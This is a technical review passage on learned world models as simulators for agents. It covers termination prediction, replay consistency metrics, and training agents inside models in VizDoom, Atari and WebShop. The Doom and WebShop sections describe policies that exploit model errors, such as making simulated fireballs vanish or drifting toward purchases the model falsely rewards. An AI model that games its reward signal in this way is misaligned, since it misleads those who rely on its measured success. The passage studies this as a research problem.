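A system that predicts the probability of an episode ending also needs a rule for using that probability. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) describes this problem for Puppeteer, which controls a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. An episode ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the floor, or after 500 steps. The world model has a head that predicts the probability of termination from the internal state and the action, and a planner uses the model to compare sequences of actions.

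During training, Puppeteer uses the real termination signals to cut off the future value wherever an episode ended, but during planning it has only predictions. The simplest approach, a hard cut, would ignore everything after a step whose predicted termination probability exceeds 0.5, so a tiny error near 0.5 would determine whether the whole future counts.

Suppose a plan earns 1 at each of three steps, followed by an estimated future value of 100, and the robot has an even chance of falling at the second step. With a hard cut at 0.5, the plan is worth 103 if the head predicts 0.48, but only 2 if it predicts 0.52. Two nearly identical plans can therefore get very different scores, and the planner's choice between them depends mostly on noise.

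Puppeteer instead keeps a running weight that starts at 1 and falls with each predicted chance of termination, never going below zero. The weight on a later step is roughly the predicted chance that the robot is still standing:

wₖ ≈ (1 − d̂₁)(1 − d̂₂) … (1 − d̂ₖ₋₁)

In the example, the third step and the future value are together worth 101. A prediction of 0.48 gives them a weight of 0.52 and the plan a value of 54.5, while a prediction of 0.52 gives the plan a value of 50.5. The gap between the two plan values shrinks from 101 to 4. Tennenholtz and colleagues had earlier done something similar in ordinary reinforcement learning by including the estimated probability of termination in the discount.

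Soft truncation reduces noise but not bias. If the head predicts a 1% chance of ending on every safe step, the weight falls to about 0.6 after 50 steps. A weighted average suits a planner, but a simulator has to signal whether the episode is over. It can draw the ending at random with the predicted probability, which gives the right frequency over many rollouts if the probabilities are correct. Ending the episode only when the probability exceeds 0.5 would not give the right frequency, because a robot with a 10% chance of falling at each step would never fall in the simulator.

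### How many endings a model foresees

WM-PPO provides some of the most detailed published measurements of predicted endings. The ScienceWorld model that kept training with the agent and the fixed copy both started from 10,291 recorded steps. Their results for the actions that the agents took were:

| Training iterations | Exact observations, updated model | Exact observations, fixed model | Endings foreseen, updated model | Endings foreseen, fixed model |
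|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 84% | 81% | 74% | 51% |
| 25–36 | 86% | 80% | 73% | 52% |
| 37–48 | 86% | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| 49–60 | 85% | 68% | 75% | 49% |

The figures for the updated model combine three training runs, while those for the fixed model come from one. Each model was also tested on its own agent's steps, so the two columns come from different tests.

Distribution shift lowered the fixed model's accuracy on observations but barely changed its recall for endings. That recall was already low in the first period, when the model's accuracy on observations was only 3 points below the updated model's. More training data probably explains much of the updated model's early lead on endings. The updated model's recall then stayed near 74% for another 36 iterations, so further training of the same kind did little to help it predict the endings it still missed.

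Endings may be hard to predict partly because they are rare. The updated model predicted 99% of the steps on which ScienceWorld rejected a command, and 99% of its predicted rejections were right. Rejections are common, making up about 40% of the steps that didn't end an episode in a sample from the same runs. An overall score for observations is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts endings.

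If a simulator missed a quarter of endings, a quarter of its episodes would run past their real end. Missed endings affect WM-PPO less because it predicts only one step ahead from a real history. After a missed ending, the critic estimates the value of a state that should not exist, but the next prediction starts from the real environment again. The measured recall comes from predictions on real histories, while a rollout would have to predict endings from text the model had generated earlier.

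The paper gives no precision for predicted endings, so the rate of false alarms is unknown, but it does contain indirect evidence. The researchers tried two actions from the same state, played both episodes to the end, and looked at pairs with different outcomes. When the model predicted that exactly one action would end the episode, the method preferred the better action in about 95% of pairs. When it predicted that neither would, the figure was 62% for the full method and 55% for the simpler version whose predictions appear in the table. False alarms can't have been very harmful in these comparisons. But a falsely predicted failure would count as correct if the agent failed later, so the 95% doesn't measure precision.

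A separate ALFWorld test measured the effect of facts missing from the history. A model trained on 48,000 steps was tested on 1,500 others. It matched 99.7% of observations that followed from facts already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. The same limit should apply to endings. A model can predict from known facts whether putting a heated mug in the right cabinet completes the task, but it can only guess at an ending caused by something hidden. The paper doesn't measure ending accuracy in ALFWorld because the observations there don't show when the task ends.

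The WM-PPO, World-Env and DWELL papers do not report the error in episode length over full rollouts. Developers who already replay recorded actions in the model could easily measure it by comparing the step at which each episode ended in the model and in the recording.

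## Replaying in the real environment what worked in the model

Open-loop replay runs recorded actions through the model. Evaluators can also do the reverse, letting an agent choose its actions inside the model and then executing the same actions in the real environment. The agent acts on the model's observations, and success is measured in the real environment. A wrong observation, a false reward or a false ending in the model can each make the replay fail.

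### Three success rates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *From Word to World*, a project also known as Word2World. It gives three success rates for each agent:

1. The agent acts directly in the real environment.
2. The agent acts in the world model, which also judges whether the task succeeded.
3. The evaluator executes the actions from the second run in the real environment, which now judges the result.

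The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the success rate from acting directly in the real environment. For example, GPT-4o-mini solved 97.4% of its TextWorld tasks directly and 100% in the world model. On replay, 69.4% succeeded, so the ratio is 69.4/97.4 = 0.71. The world model had predicted success in every episode, so the 30.6% that failed on replay were false successes.

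Comparing the success rate in the world model with the success rate on replay usually gives only the difference between the numbers of false successes and false failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 45.6% of its ScienceWorld episodes according to the world model, but 58.0% succeeded on replay. At least 12% of its episodes were therefore false failures, as would happen if the world model often failed to recognise a completed task.

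### Results in four environments

Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4o playing the training tasks. They collected 40,000 episodes each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. They kept the failed episodes and fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the recordings to predict the environment's next response. A fifth environment, StableToolBench, consists of single calls to software tools, so it has no action sequences to replay. The Qwen model's predictions exactly matched 48.9% of StableToolBench's responses.

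Seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, took part in the replay test. Their average results with the Qwen world model were:

| Environment | One-step exact match | Success acting directly | Success in the model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
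| WebShop | 79% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

With the Llama world model, the ratios were 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76.

One-step accuracy did not predict the ratio well. The Qwen model matched fewer responses in TextWorld than in WebShop, yet far more of its TextWorld action sequences worked in the real environment. This is partly because some mismatched responses were only harmless rewordings, but the tasks may explain more. In Li and colleagues' TextWorld example, the instructions list the steps in order: open the trunk, take the key, unlock the door, go east, and so on. An agent that follows such a list can produce a working sequence with little help from the model's observations. A high ratio is stronger evidence of the model's accuracy in ALFWorld, where the agent has to search for objects.

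But the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld models start from a full description of the initial state, so they can look up many hidden facts. In ScienceWorld, the description even includes the subgoals that the game uses to track progress. The model also had a description of each room in a test on new ALFWorld rooms, where the ratio was 0.94 for rearranged rooms and 0.96 for unfamiliar ones. The test therefore shows that the model can apply the game's rules to a new layout, but not that it can guess what an unseen room contains.

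### Starting from real search results

WebShop's search results depend on a product catalogue that the world model has seen only in part, through recorded episodes. When Li and colleagues started GPT-4o's rollouts from real search results, its consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of the lost consistency for this agent evidently came from invented search results, and the world model could simulate the rest of the shopping trip well enough.

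This remedy is practical wherever one kind of response is hard to predict but easy to obtain. It requires access to the real search engine or a store of saved results, and an agent that searches again later in the episode would also need real results for the new query. The published result covers only GPT-4o, the agent whose behaviour the model had been trained on.

### Agents unlike the one in the recordings

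GPT-4o-mini had ratios of 0.70 in ScienceWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop, all well below the averages. Li and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since a weaker agent takes actions that GPT-4o rarely took. To test this, they trained one ScienceWorld model on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, had a ratio of 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second.

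The ratio makes this gain look larger than it was, because GPT-4o-mini solves only 12.6% of the tasks directly and a few extra successes change its ratio a lot. Its success on replay rose from 6.2% to 10.3%. For the four agents whose episodes were in neither training set, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but their average success on replay rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82 with the mixed recordings. More varied recordings helped the weakest agent, but this experiment doesn't show a general improvement.

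The averaging method can also change the result. The WebShop figure of 0.67 is the average replay rate divided by the average direct rate, which gives more weight to agents that solve many tasks. The plain average of the seven agents' ratios is 0.59.

### Counting the same tasks

The consistency ratio compares two success rates without checking whether they come from the same tasks. It can also exceed 1. With the Llama world model, GPT-4-turbo solved 36.8% of ScienceWorld tasks directly in the real environment and 44.1% on replay, a ratio of 1.20. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean the world model is better than a perfect one, and averaging 1.20 with a ratio of 0.80 from another test would give 1.00, which obscures the lower result.

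In *Beyond State Consistency* (April 2026), Huang and colleagues replace it with a pairwise ratio. Let R be the set of tasks that the agent solves directly and W the set it solves on replay. The two measures are:

consistency ratio = |W| / |R|

pairwise ratio = |R ∩ W| / |R|

The pairwise ratio is the fraction of directly successful tasks that also succeeded on replay. It can't exceed 1, and a new success on one task can't make up for a loss on another.

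The consistency ratio and the pairwise ratio can differ widely. In WebShop, the agent Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks when acting directly and 24 on replay, for a consistency ratio of 0.83. It solved only 10 tasks both ways, so its pairwise ratio was 0.345. The other 14 successful replays were on tasks that the agent had failed when acting directly.

Chance can lower the pairwise ratio even if the model is perfect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. A perfect model would give a consistency ratio of about 1 but a pairwise ratio of about 0.5. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by having each agent always choose its most likely output. For an agent that samples its outputs, a second direct run on the same tasks would show how high the pairwise ratio could be with a perfect model.

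The pairwise ratio also leaves out every task that the agent fails when acting directly in the real environment, where a model that is too easy can distort the results most. In TextWorld, Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 tasks directly but 85 in the model, so its pairwise ratio would be zero divided by zero. The larger Qwen3-1.7B solved 7 directly and 75 in the model. Screening weak agents in this model would badly overrate them, so an evaluator also needs to count the tasks that the agent solves only in the model.

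### Shopping trips that don't end

Many of the lost WebShop tasks were episodes that never finished. Huang and colleagues found that four Qwen3 agents averaged between 8 and 17 steps per episode in the real WebShop and never reached the 50-step limit. In Word2World's model, between 86% and 96% of their episodes reached it.

The agents also failed differently in the model than in the real environment. In the real environment, the weaker agents most often bought the wrong item, and the stronger ones most often stopped before buying anything. In the model, almost every failure was an episode that ran out of time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't faithfully reproduce the signal that a purchase is complete, and that agents get stuck in loops as long web pages build up in their history, but their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

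GPT-4o's results show how much the time limit matters. Its pairwise ratio was 0.76 over all the tasks it had solved directly, but 1.00 over those whose episode in the model ended before the limit, so every task it lost had run to the limit in the model. Although GPT-5's success rate was 39.0% both directly and in the model, its pairwise ratio was 0.73, and 62% of its episodes in the model ran to the limit.

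### The missing product

The tests of single predictions showed that measures of text similarity can rank a page that lacks the product the agent needs above one that includes it. Huang and colleagues compared such measures with two that depend on the agent's next action. They took 100 real observations and made two altered copies of each, one without some irrelevant content and one without the item the agent needed next. A good measure should give the second copy the lower score.

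| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Needed item removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word F1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agent chooses the same action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Recorded next action stays equally likely | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The first three measures rank the two copies in the wrong order because the needed item takes up only a few words, while the irrelevant content takes up many. The judge compared the two texts without being told what the agent was about to do. Exact match gave both copies zero, so it didn't distinguish them either.

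Asking an agent to choose an action gets the order right, but it gives only a yes or no for each page. The measure in the last row is more fine-grained, so it is more useful as a training reward.

### Training the model to preserve the next action

That last measure is the basis of behaviour-consistency training. It uses a reference agent, a language model that stays fixed throughout. The reference agent reads the history and the real observation, and the evaluator records the probability it gives to the next action in the recording. The reference agent then does the same with the predicted observation. If p and p̂ are the two average probabilities per token (as geometric means), the reward is:

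exp(−|ln p̂ − ln p|) = min(p, p̂) / max(p, p̂)

Suppose the recorded action is to click on a jacket. With the real page, the reference agent gives the click's tokens an average probability of 0.8. If the predicted page leaves out the jacket, the probability might fall to 0.08, for a reward of 0.1. A predicted page that leaves out other products might give 0.72, for a reward of 0.9. The reward also falls if the predicted page makes the action more likely than the real page did, which discourages the model from making tasks easier, for instance by showing only the jacket.

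Huang and colleagues started from Word2World's models and trained them on 4,321 WebShop steps and 6,000 TextWorld steps. As in RLVR-World, the model makes several predictions for the same step and learns by comparing their rewards. After its earlier training, the model's five predictions were nearly identical, so the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.3 to vary them.

The pairwise ratios of four agents in WebShop, with the world model based on Qwen2.5-7B, were:

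| Training of the world model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.345 | 0.455 | 0.760 | 0.730 |
| Word F1 as reward | 0.310 | 0.424 | 0.763 | 0.740 |
| Reference agent Qwen3-8B | 0.483 | 0.485 | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| Reference agent Ministral-3-8B | 0.345 | 0.576 | 0.763 | 0.782 |
| Reference agent Llama-3.1-8B | 0.379 | 0.455 | 0.763 | 0.730 |

The largest gain, from 0.345 to 0.483, is the difference between 10 and 14 preserved tasks. It occurred when Qwen3-8B was both the reference agent and the agent tested. With Ministral as the reference, that gain disappeared, but Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 did better than with any other reference. GPT-5's rise from 0.730 to 0.740 with the Qwen reference is a difference of about one task.

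The method also helps agents unrelated to the reference. With a Llama-based world model and Qwen3-8B as the reference, the two GPT agents gained 0.078 on average and the two Qwen agents 0.040. Across all 16 combinations of environment, world model and agent, the pairwise ratio rose in 13 and stayed the same in three, with an average gain of 0.05. Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences between individual results may be chance.

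The weak agents in TextWorld benefited most clearly. The number of tasks that Qwen3-0.6B solved only in the model fell from 85 to 19, and for Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 69 to 34. One-step exact match in TextWorld also rose, from 64.7% to 73.1%, although the reward did not require matching text. In WebShop, exact match hardly changed with the Qwen-based model and fell slightly with the Llama-based one.

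One TextWorld episode shows that the retrained model can still get details wrong when the task doesn't depend on them. The agent had to take a lettuce from a refrigerator and put it on the stove. The model's refrigerator held a bell pepper and a lettuce, while the real one held some chips and a lettuce. The agent needed only the lettuce, so it succeeded. In the original model, the agent wandered from the kitchen into the living room, and the way back no longer existed. It went in circles until it reached the 50-step limit.

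The reward checks only one action per step, the one GPT-4o took in the recording. When several actions are reasonable, a predicted page can leave the likelihood of that action unchanged but change which of the others looks best, so another agent might choose differently.

### One false placement

Replay can reveal that a world model is bad even when the agent's success rates in the model and the real environment are similar. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (October 2026) reports an extreme case on 100 ALFWorld tasks. An agent succeeded in 93% of them when acting in the real environment and in 97% when a prompted language model simulated the environment. But when the actions it took in the simulation were replayed in the real environment, only 3% of the episodes succeeded, a consistency ratio of 0.03.

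In one of these episodes, the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. At step 17 it tried to put down the first with the verb "put", which this version of ALFWorld doesn't accept. The model predicted that the box was now on the table. The agent then picked up the second box and put it down with the same verb, and the model predicted success. On replay in the real environment, the first "put" did nothing, so the agent was still holding the first box and couldn't pick up the second, and the last command also failed.

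The study's own state-tracking system, with a reference book compiled from 40 ALFWorld episodes, correctly reported that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for the list of commands, found that the right verb was "move" and finished the task. With this system, 88% of episodes succeeded in the model and 85% on replay, and the ratio was 0.91. On 40 ScienceWorld tasks, the ratio was 0.53 for the prompted model and 0.71 for the state-tracking system. In both environments, the agent had a higher success rate with the less accurate model, because invalid actions worked in it.

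### What fixed actions leave out

The tissue-box episode also shows why a failed replay is weak evidence about the agent, which can't react during a replay when a command does nothing. The 3% is a fair measure of how many of the model's episodes would make correct demonstrations for training another agent, but it greatly underestimates the agent's success rate in the real environment, which was 93%.

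Replay underrates even a perfect model when the environment is random. Suppose an agent in the maze tries the door and takes the way round if it is shut, so it always reaches the goal when acting directly. The door is open 80% of the time in both the real maze and an accurate model, but the two agree in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. When they disagree, the remaining actions no longer fit the agent's position, so the consistency ratio is 0.68. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the door's state in advance and including it in the model's input, much as Li and colleagues do with the contents of ALFWorld's cabinets, but live websites rarely allow such a reset.

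A model with a low ratio can also be useful when only short predictions are needed. Huang and colleagues had agents in the real WebShop propose five actions at each step, see the model's predicted page for each, and execute the best. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 24.0% with Word2World's original model, which preserved only 10 of its 29 tasks on replay. With the retrained model, the rate was 25.5%, so the much better pairwise ratio added little. Every prediction started from a real page, so errors couldn't build up.

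Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from an even narrower use of the model. Buying a product ends a WebShop episode, so they had agents use the model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to four checks per episode, all seven agents improved by 1.6 to 9.3 percentage points. More checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points with a limit of two checks but only 7.9 with a limit of 50, perhaps because each rejected purchase made the episode less like those the model had learned from.

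## Agents trained inside the model and tested outside it

A policy trained in the model, unlike a replayed sequence of actions, can react to what the real environment returns. Its score there is therefore the most direct test of a model built for training policies. Training also gives a policy many chances to find the model's errors.

Even errors that average out to zero can mislead a learner. Suppose 100 policies all have a real return of 0.5, and the model's estimates of their returns have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is likely to be about 0.75. Because the real returns are equal, a learner that keeps the policy with the highest estimate picks the one whose return the model overestimates most.

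### The Doom experiment

In VizDoom's fireball scenario, the score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained their world model on episodes of random play. An encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network predicts the next frame's numbers and the probability that the agent has died, and the simulated episode ends when that probability exceeds 50%. The policy is a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the policy in the model and favoured those that survived longest.

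The network predicts the next code as a mixture of five Gaussians, so one component can represent a monster firing and another a monster not firing. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes how the model samples from this mixture by raising the odds of each component to the power 1/τ. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% probability of firing, which is odds of 1 to 9. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. At 0.5 they fall to 1 to 81, and at 0.1 to about 1 to 3.5 billion. At 1.15 the probability rises to 13%. A higher temperature also widens each Gaussian, which makes the fireballs' paths less predictable.

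Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the game. The average scores, with standard deviations, were:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

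At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the limit in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so it got a near-perfect score without having to dodge or exploit anything.

In early experiments, however, Ha and Schmidhuber saw an agent exploit the model. In some rollouts, the agent's movements kept the monsters from ever firing, and if a fireball began to form, its movements made the fireball disappear. A fireball in the model exists only as a pattern in the predicted code and the network's memory, and the agent's actions help determine both. Some sequences of movements can therefore lead the network to a state where it predicts no fireball. The policy received the network's memory as an input, which made such sequences easier to find.

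Adding noise at every step makes it harder for the agent to prevent fireballs by steering the model into a particular internal state. Fireballs can still appear, so the same movements often fail. To score well, the policy has to survive many different outcomes of the same movements, which favours learning to dodge the fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the agent scored higher in the game than in the model. Its game score of 1,092 also beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the agent learned less, although its scores in the game varied much less.

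Scores in the model didn't help in choosing the temperature. The agent that scored highest in the model scored lowest in the game, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.7. Checking the model's pictures could also have misled, because the model couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room, yet the agent trained at temperature 1.15 did well in the game.

### SimPLe

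Random play covers the fireball room well enough to train a model, but it rarely reaches the later parts of harder games. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, therefore collected new recordings as the agent improved. Their system, SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), repeats three steps 15 times:

1. The current policy plays 6,400 steps of the real game.
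2. The world model trains on the recordings.
3. The policy trains in the updated model.

The agent takes about 100,000 steps in the real game (roughly two hours of play, some of it random at the start) and 15.2 million steps in the model.

The model receives the last four frames and an action, and predicts the next frame and the reward. It does not predict the end of an episode. The reward output has only three classes, presumably for a loss, no change and a gain, so the agent learns whether an action scores but not how much. The model's training ignores any pixel whose correct colour already has a predicted probability above 97%. Otherwise, large areas of background could outweigh a small object that matters, such as the ball in Pong.

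Like MBPO's branched rollouts, SimPLe's rollouts start from random moments in the real recordings and end with an estimate of the value still to come. They last 50 steps, though 25 steps worked about as well and 100 slightly worse. The design of the model mattered more than the rollout length. On the submarine game Seaquest, 1,000-step rollouts without random starts gave much worse results, but this test changed both the length and the starting points.

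Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a strong learner that uses no model, on 26 games. Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to match SimPLe's score on more than half of them, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. But other researchers later tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, and each method then scored higher on 13 games. SimPLe's early lead over PPO, another learner without a model, had disappeared by 500,000 real steps. SimPLe also saved no computing time, because its model took about 32 milliseconds per frame and the Atari emulator took about 0.4.

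Some of the model's errors did little harm. It sometimes split the ball in Pong in two and showed the wrong number of opponents in Kung Fu Master, but policies trained in the model could still play the real games. Errors in small objects were more serious. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, bullets tended to vanish from the predicted frames, so an agent couldn't learn to respond to them.

If the model wrongly predicts a reward, the policy goes to collect it, and new recordings can correct the error. But if the model wrongly predicts that a place is worthless, the policy stays away and the error can persist. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their failed Freeway runs. When early recordings covered too little of the road, the chicken could disappear from the model's predictions as it moved up the screen. In one run, the final policy moved the chicken to the second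 lane and waited for a car to hit it.

### Mixing real and simulated shopping

Language agents could benefit from simulated practice because web pages load slowly and some actions, such as purchases, can't be undone. Mao and colleagues tested this in WebShop, using the Word2World project's shopping model as the simulator. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 16 tasks per update, with eight attempts at each. In the world model, the reward is the model's prediction of whether the purchase meets every requirement.

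Mao and colleagues trained the agent entirely in the real WebShop, entirely in the model, and with several mixtures. The success rates on 200 test tasks, always in the real WebShop, were:

| Training | Share of groups in the real WebShop | Update 90 | Update 120 | Update 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real WebShop only | 100% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Model only | 0% | 41.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Random half of the groups in each | 50% | 53.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
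| 75 real updates, then model | 50% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| 75 model updates, then real | 50% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a falling real share | 60% | 57.5% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a rising real share | 60% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| 30 real updates, then a random half | 60% | 59.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |

Agents trained only in the model did clearly worse than agents trained only in the real WebShop. Agents that trained in the real WebShop for the first 30 updates and then in both finished slightly ahead of those trained only in the real WebShop, while using 40% fewer real groups.

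The size of that lead is uncertain. The best mixture rose from 52.5% to 68.5% in its last 30 updates, so a different stopping point could have changed the ranking. Real training alone had reached 66.0% at update 90, after using as many real groups as each of these mixtures used in total. The difference between 66.0% and 68.5% is five tasks, and each schedule ran only once.

One example suggests how training in the real environment and training in the model might complement each other. Agents had 15 actions to buy a shirt. The agent trained in the real environment kept searching and found a suitable shirt too late to buy it. The agent trained in the model found the shirt on its second action, but then kept reselecting the colour, fit and size and never bought it. The agent trained on the best mixture of the two found the shirt just as quickly and bought it on its sixth action. Mao and colleagues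 chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

Real practice provides both real pages and real rewards. To isolate the rewards, Mao and colleagues continued training one agent in two ways, with simulated pages in both. After 30 more updates, the version with real rewards succeeded on 60.0% of tasks and the version with the model's rewards on 51.0%. (In both versions, the model predicted each page from the real history instead of from its own earlier pages.)

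Real pages also matter. In another set of runs, the agent trained in the model for 75 updates, and then a random half of the groups got either real pages and rewards or real rewards alone, depending on the run. At update 150, success was 63.5% with real pages and rewards, 54.0% with real rewards alone, and 56.5% with training purely in the model. Real rewards alone had been ahead of pure model training at updates 90 and 120.

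### False successes during training

To find out how often the model's rewards were wrong, Mao and colleagues took nine saved policies from different runs and stages of training. Each policy made eight attempts at the same 128 tasks in the model. The researchers then replayed all 9,216 attempts in the real WebShop. Depending on the policy, the model had mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of them. For the agent trained only in the model, the results were:

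| Update | False successes | False failures | Share of attempts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 8 | 4.4% |
| 60 | 118 | 11 | 12.6% |
| 75 | 131 | 12 | 14.0% |

The world model and the tasks stayed the same throughout, so the increase came from the change in the policy. Part of it is expected, since a policy that completes more purchases gives the model more chances to count a bad one as a success. But between updates 30 and 60, success on the 200 test tasks rose by a factor of 1.6, from 29.5% to 48.5%, while false successes rose by a factor of 3.2. Training apparently shifted the policy towards purchases that the model wrongly counted as successes.

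A fidelity score can't detect this. The model would have scored the same on fixed recordings at updates 30 and 75, because neither the model nor the recordings would have changed. Checking the simulated pages for visible mistakes would not have been much better. In a separate sample of 512 training attempts, 456 led to real pages whose clickable options differed from the simulated ones, but only 11 had the wrong final reward.

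The exploitation was much milder than in Doom. The agent trained only in the model improved in the real WebShop, from 29.5% at update 30 to 56.5% at update 150, even though it was learning from more false successes.

One wrong reward can affect a whole group of attempts because the learner compares the attempts with each other. In one task, the agent had to find a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood, priced under $20. In most of the eight attempts, it bought a suitable meat rub. In one, it bought a children's protein shake that the simulated page listed at $100 and in other sizes, but the model still predicted success. That attempt's advantage was +0.24 with the model's reward and −1.64 with the real one. Correcting this one reward changed the group's eight advantages by an average of 0.82.

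Of the 1,152 groups that Mao and colleagues replayed, 434 contained a wrong reward, and in 422 of these the error changed the advantages. In each of the other 12, all eight rewards were identical and wrong. The advantages in these groups are zero with or without the error, so the agent would learn nothing from them even if the rewards were corrected. In one such group, the agent bought shorts eight times, and the model predicted that every purchase would succeed, but all eight failed in the real WebShop.

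False successes caused most of the error in the advantages. Correcting only these would have removed 72% to 90% of it, depending on the policy, compared with 9% to 25% for correcting only false failures. Correcting false successes also helped more in a training experiment, where success rates were 60.5% after correcting false successes, 52.5% after correcting false failures and 45.0% after correcting neither. Correcting both gave only 55.0%, although it should have worked at least as well as correcting false successes alone, so chance probably moved some of these single runs by several points.

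In ALFWorld, by contrast, Mao and colleagues found more false failures (97) than false successes (45) among 2,560 simulated attempts at household tasks. A false failure discourages the agent from repeating something that worked. The prompted ALFWorld model in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* instead let invalid commands succeed. The most common type of error therefore depends on how developers build the model as well as on the environment.

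### Choosing which attempts to execute

Executing every attempt would correct all the rewards but give up the savings from simulation. Mao and colleagues therefore executed four of the 16 groups in each update. For these groups, they replaced the model's rewards with real ones and kept the simulated pages.

An obvious choice is to execute the groups with the most rewards that are likely to be wrong. Mao and colleagues instead look for groups whose advantages are likely to change the most. A simple classifier reads each simulated attempt and estimates the probability that the same actions would succeed in the real WebShop. The method then draws M = 128 possible sets of real rewards for each group of K = 8 attempts and calculates

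q = (1/MK) Σₘ Σᵢ |Aᵢ(drawn rewardsₘ) − Aᵢ(model's rewards)|

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and the four groups with the highest q go to the real WebShop.

For example, suppose the model predicts eight successes in one group, but each has only a 1% chance of being real. Nearly all eight rewards are wrong, but there is a 92% chance that execution would show every attempt to be a failure, which would leave all the advantages at zero. Another group has four successes and four failures, and the only doubtful reward is a success with a 50% chance of being real. If that success is false, its advantage falls from about +0.9 to −0.7, and the other seven advantages change too. The expected change, q, is about 0.05 for the first group and 0.21 for the mixed group, so the method executes the mixed group.

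Starting from an agent that had trained in the model for 75 updates, Mao and colleagues trained it for another 45 with each of several rules. The results in the real WebShop were:

| Groups chosen for execution | 200 test tasks | 500 development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Largest spread in the model's rewards | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Most likely errors | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0% | 62.0% |

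The 7.5-point lead over random choice on the test tasks probably overstates the benefit. Each row comes from one training run, and the run with random choice seems to have scored low by chance. Random choice reached 62.0% when Mao and colleagues executed only two groups per update and 58.5% when they executed eight, and executing four should not be worse than executing two. With two groups, random choice also beat the new rule, which scored 59.5%.

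The best evidence comes from agents trained from scratch with three random seeds. The new rule beat random choice with all three, by an average of 2.5 points on the test tasks and 3.0 on the development tasks. It also beat random choice with four other learning methods, by 0.5 to 6.0 points on the test tasks, but each of these methods was run with only one seed.

Mao and colleagues had reserved another 500 tasks for a single comparison, fixed in advance, between the new rule and random choice. Both agents were trained with WMRL, the method that calibrates predicted rewards. The agent trained with the new rule succeeded on 66.4% of these tasks and the agent trained with random choice on 64.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The new-rule agent failed to buy anything on 6 tasks, compared with 65 for the random-choice agent, but most of its extra purchases missed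 a requirement.

Collecting the classifier's training data also took up to 99,197 actions in the real WebShop, nearly three times as many as one full training run used for its checks. The classifier can be reused across many runs without collecting this data again. A version trained on 1,024 examples needed at most 7,686 actions, and the one run that tested it produced an equally good agent.

### Qwen-AgentWorld and Simia

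Two other projects report that agents can learn more from a simulator than from the real environment. In June 2026, *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced two world models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that simulate seven kinds of environment. Their training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next token in recorded interactions and in texts on subjects such as law and medicine. When a response merely echoes the agent's input, only 5% of its tokens count towards the loss.
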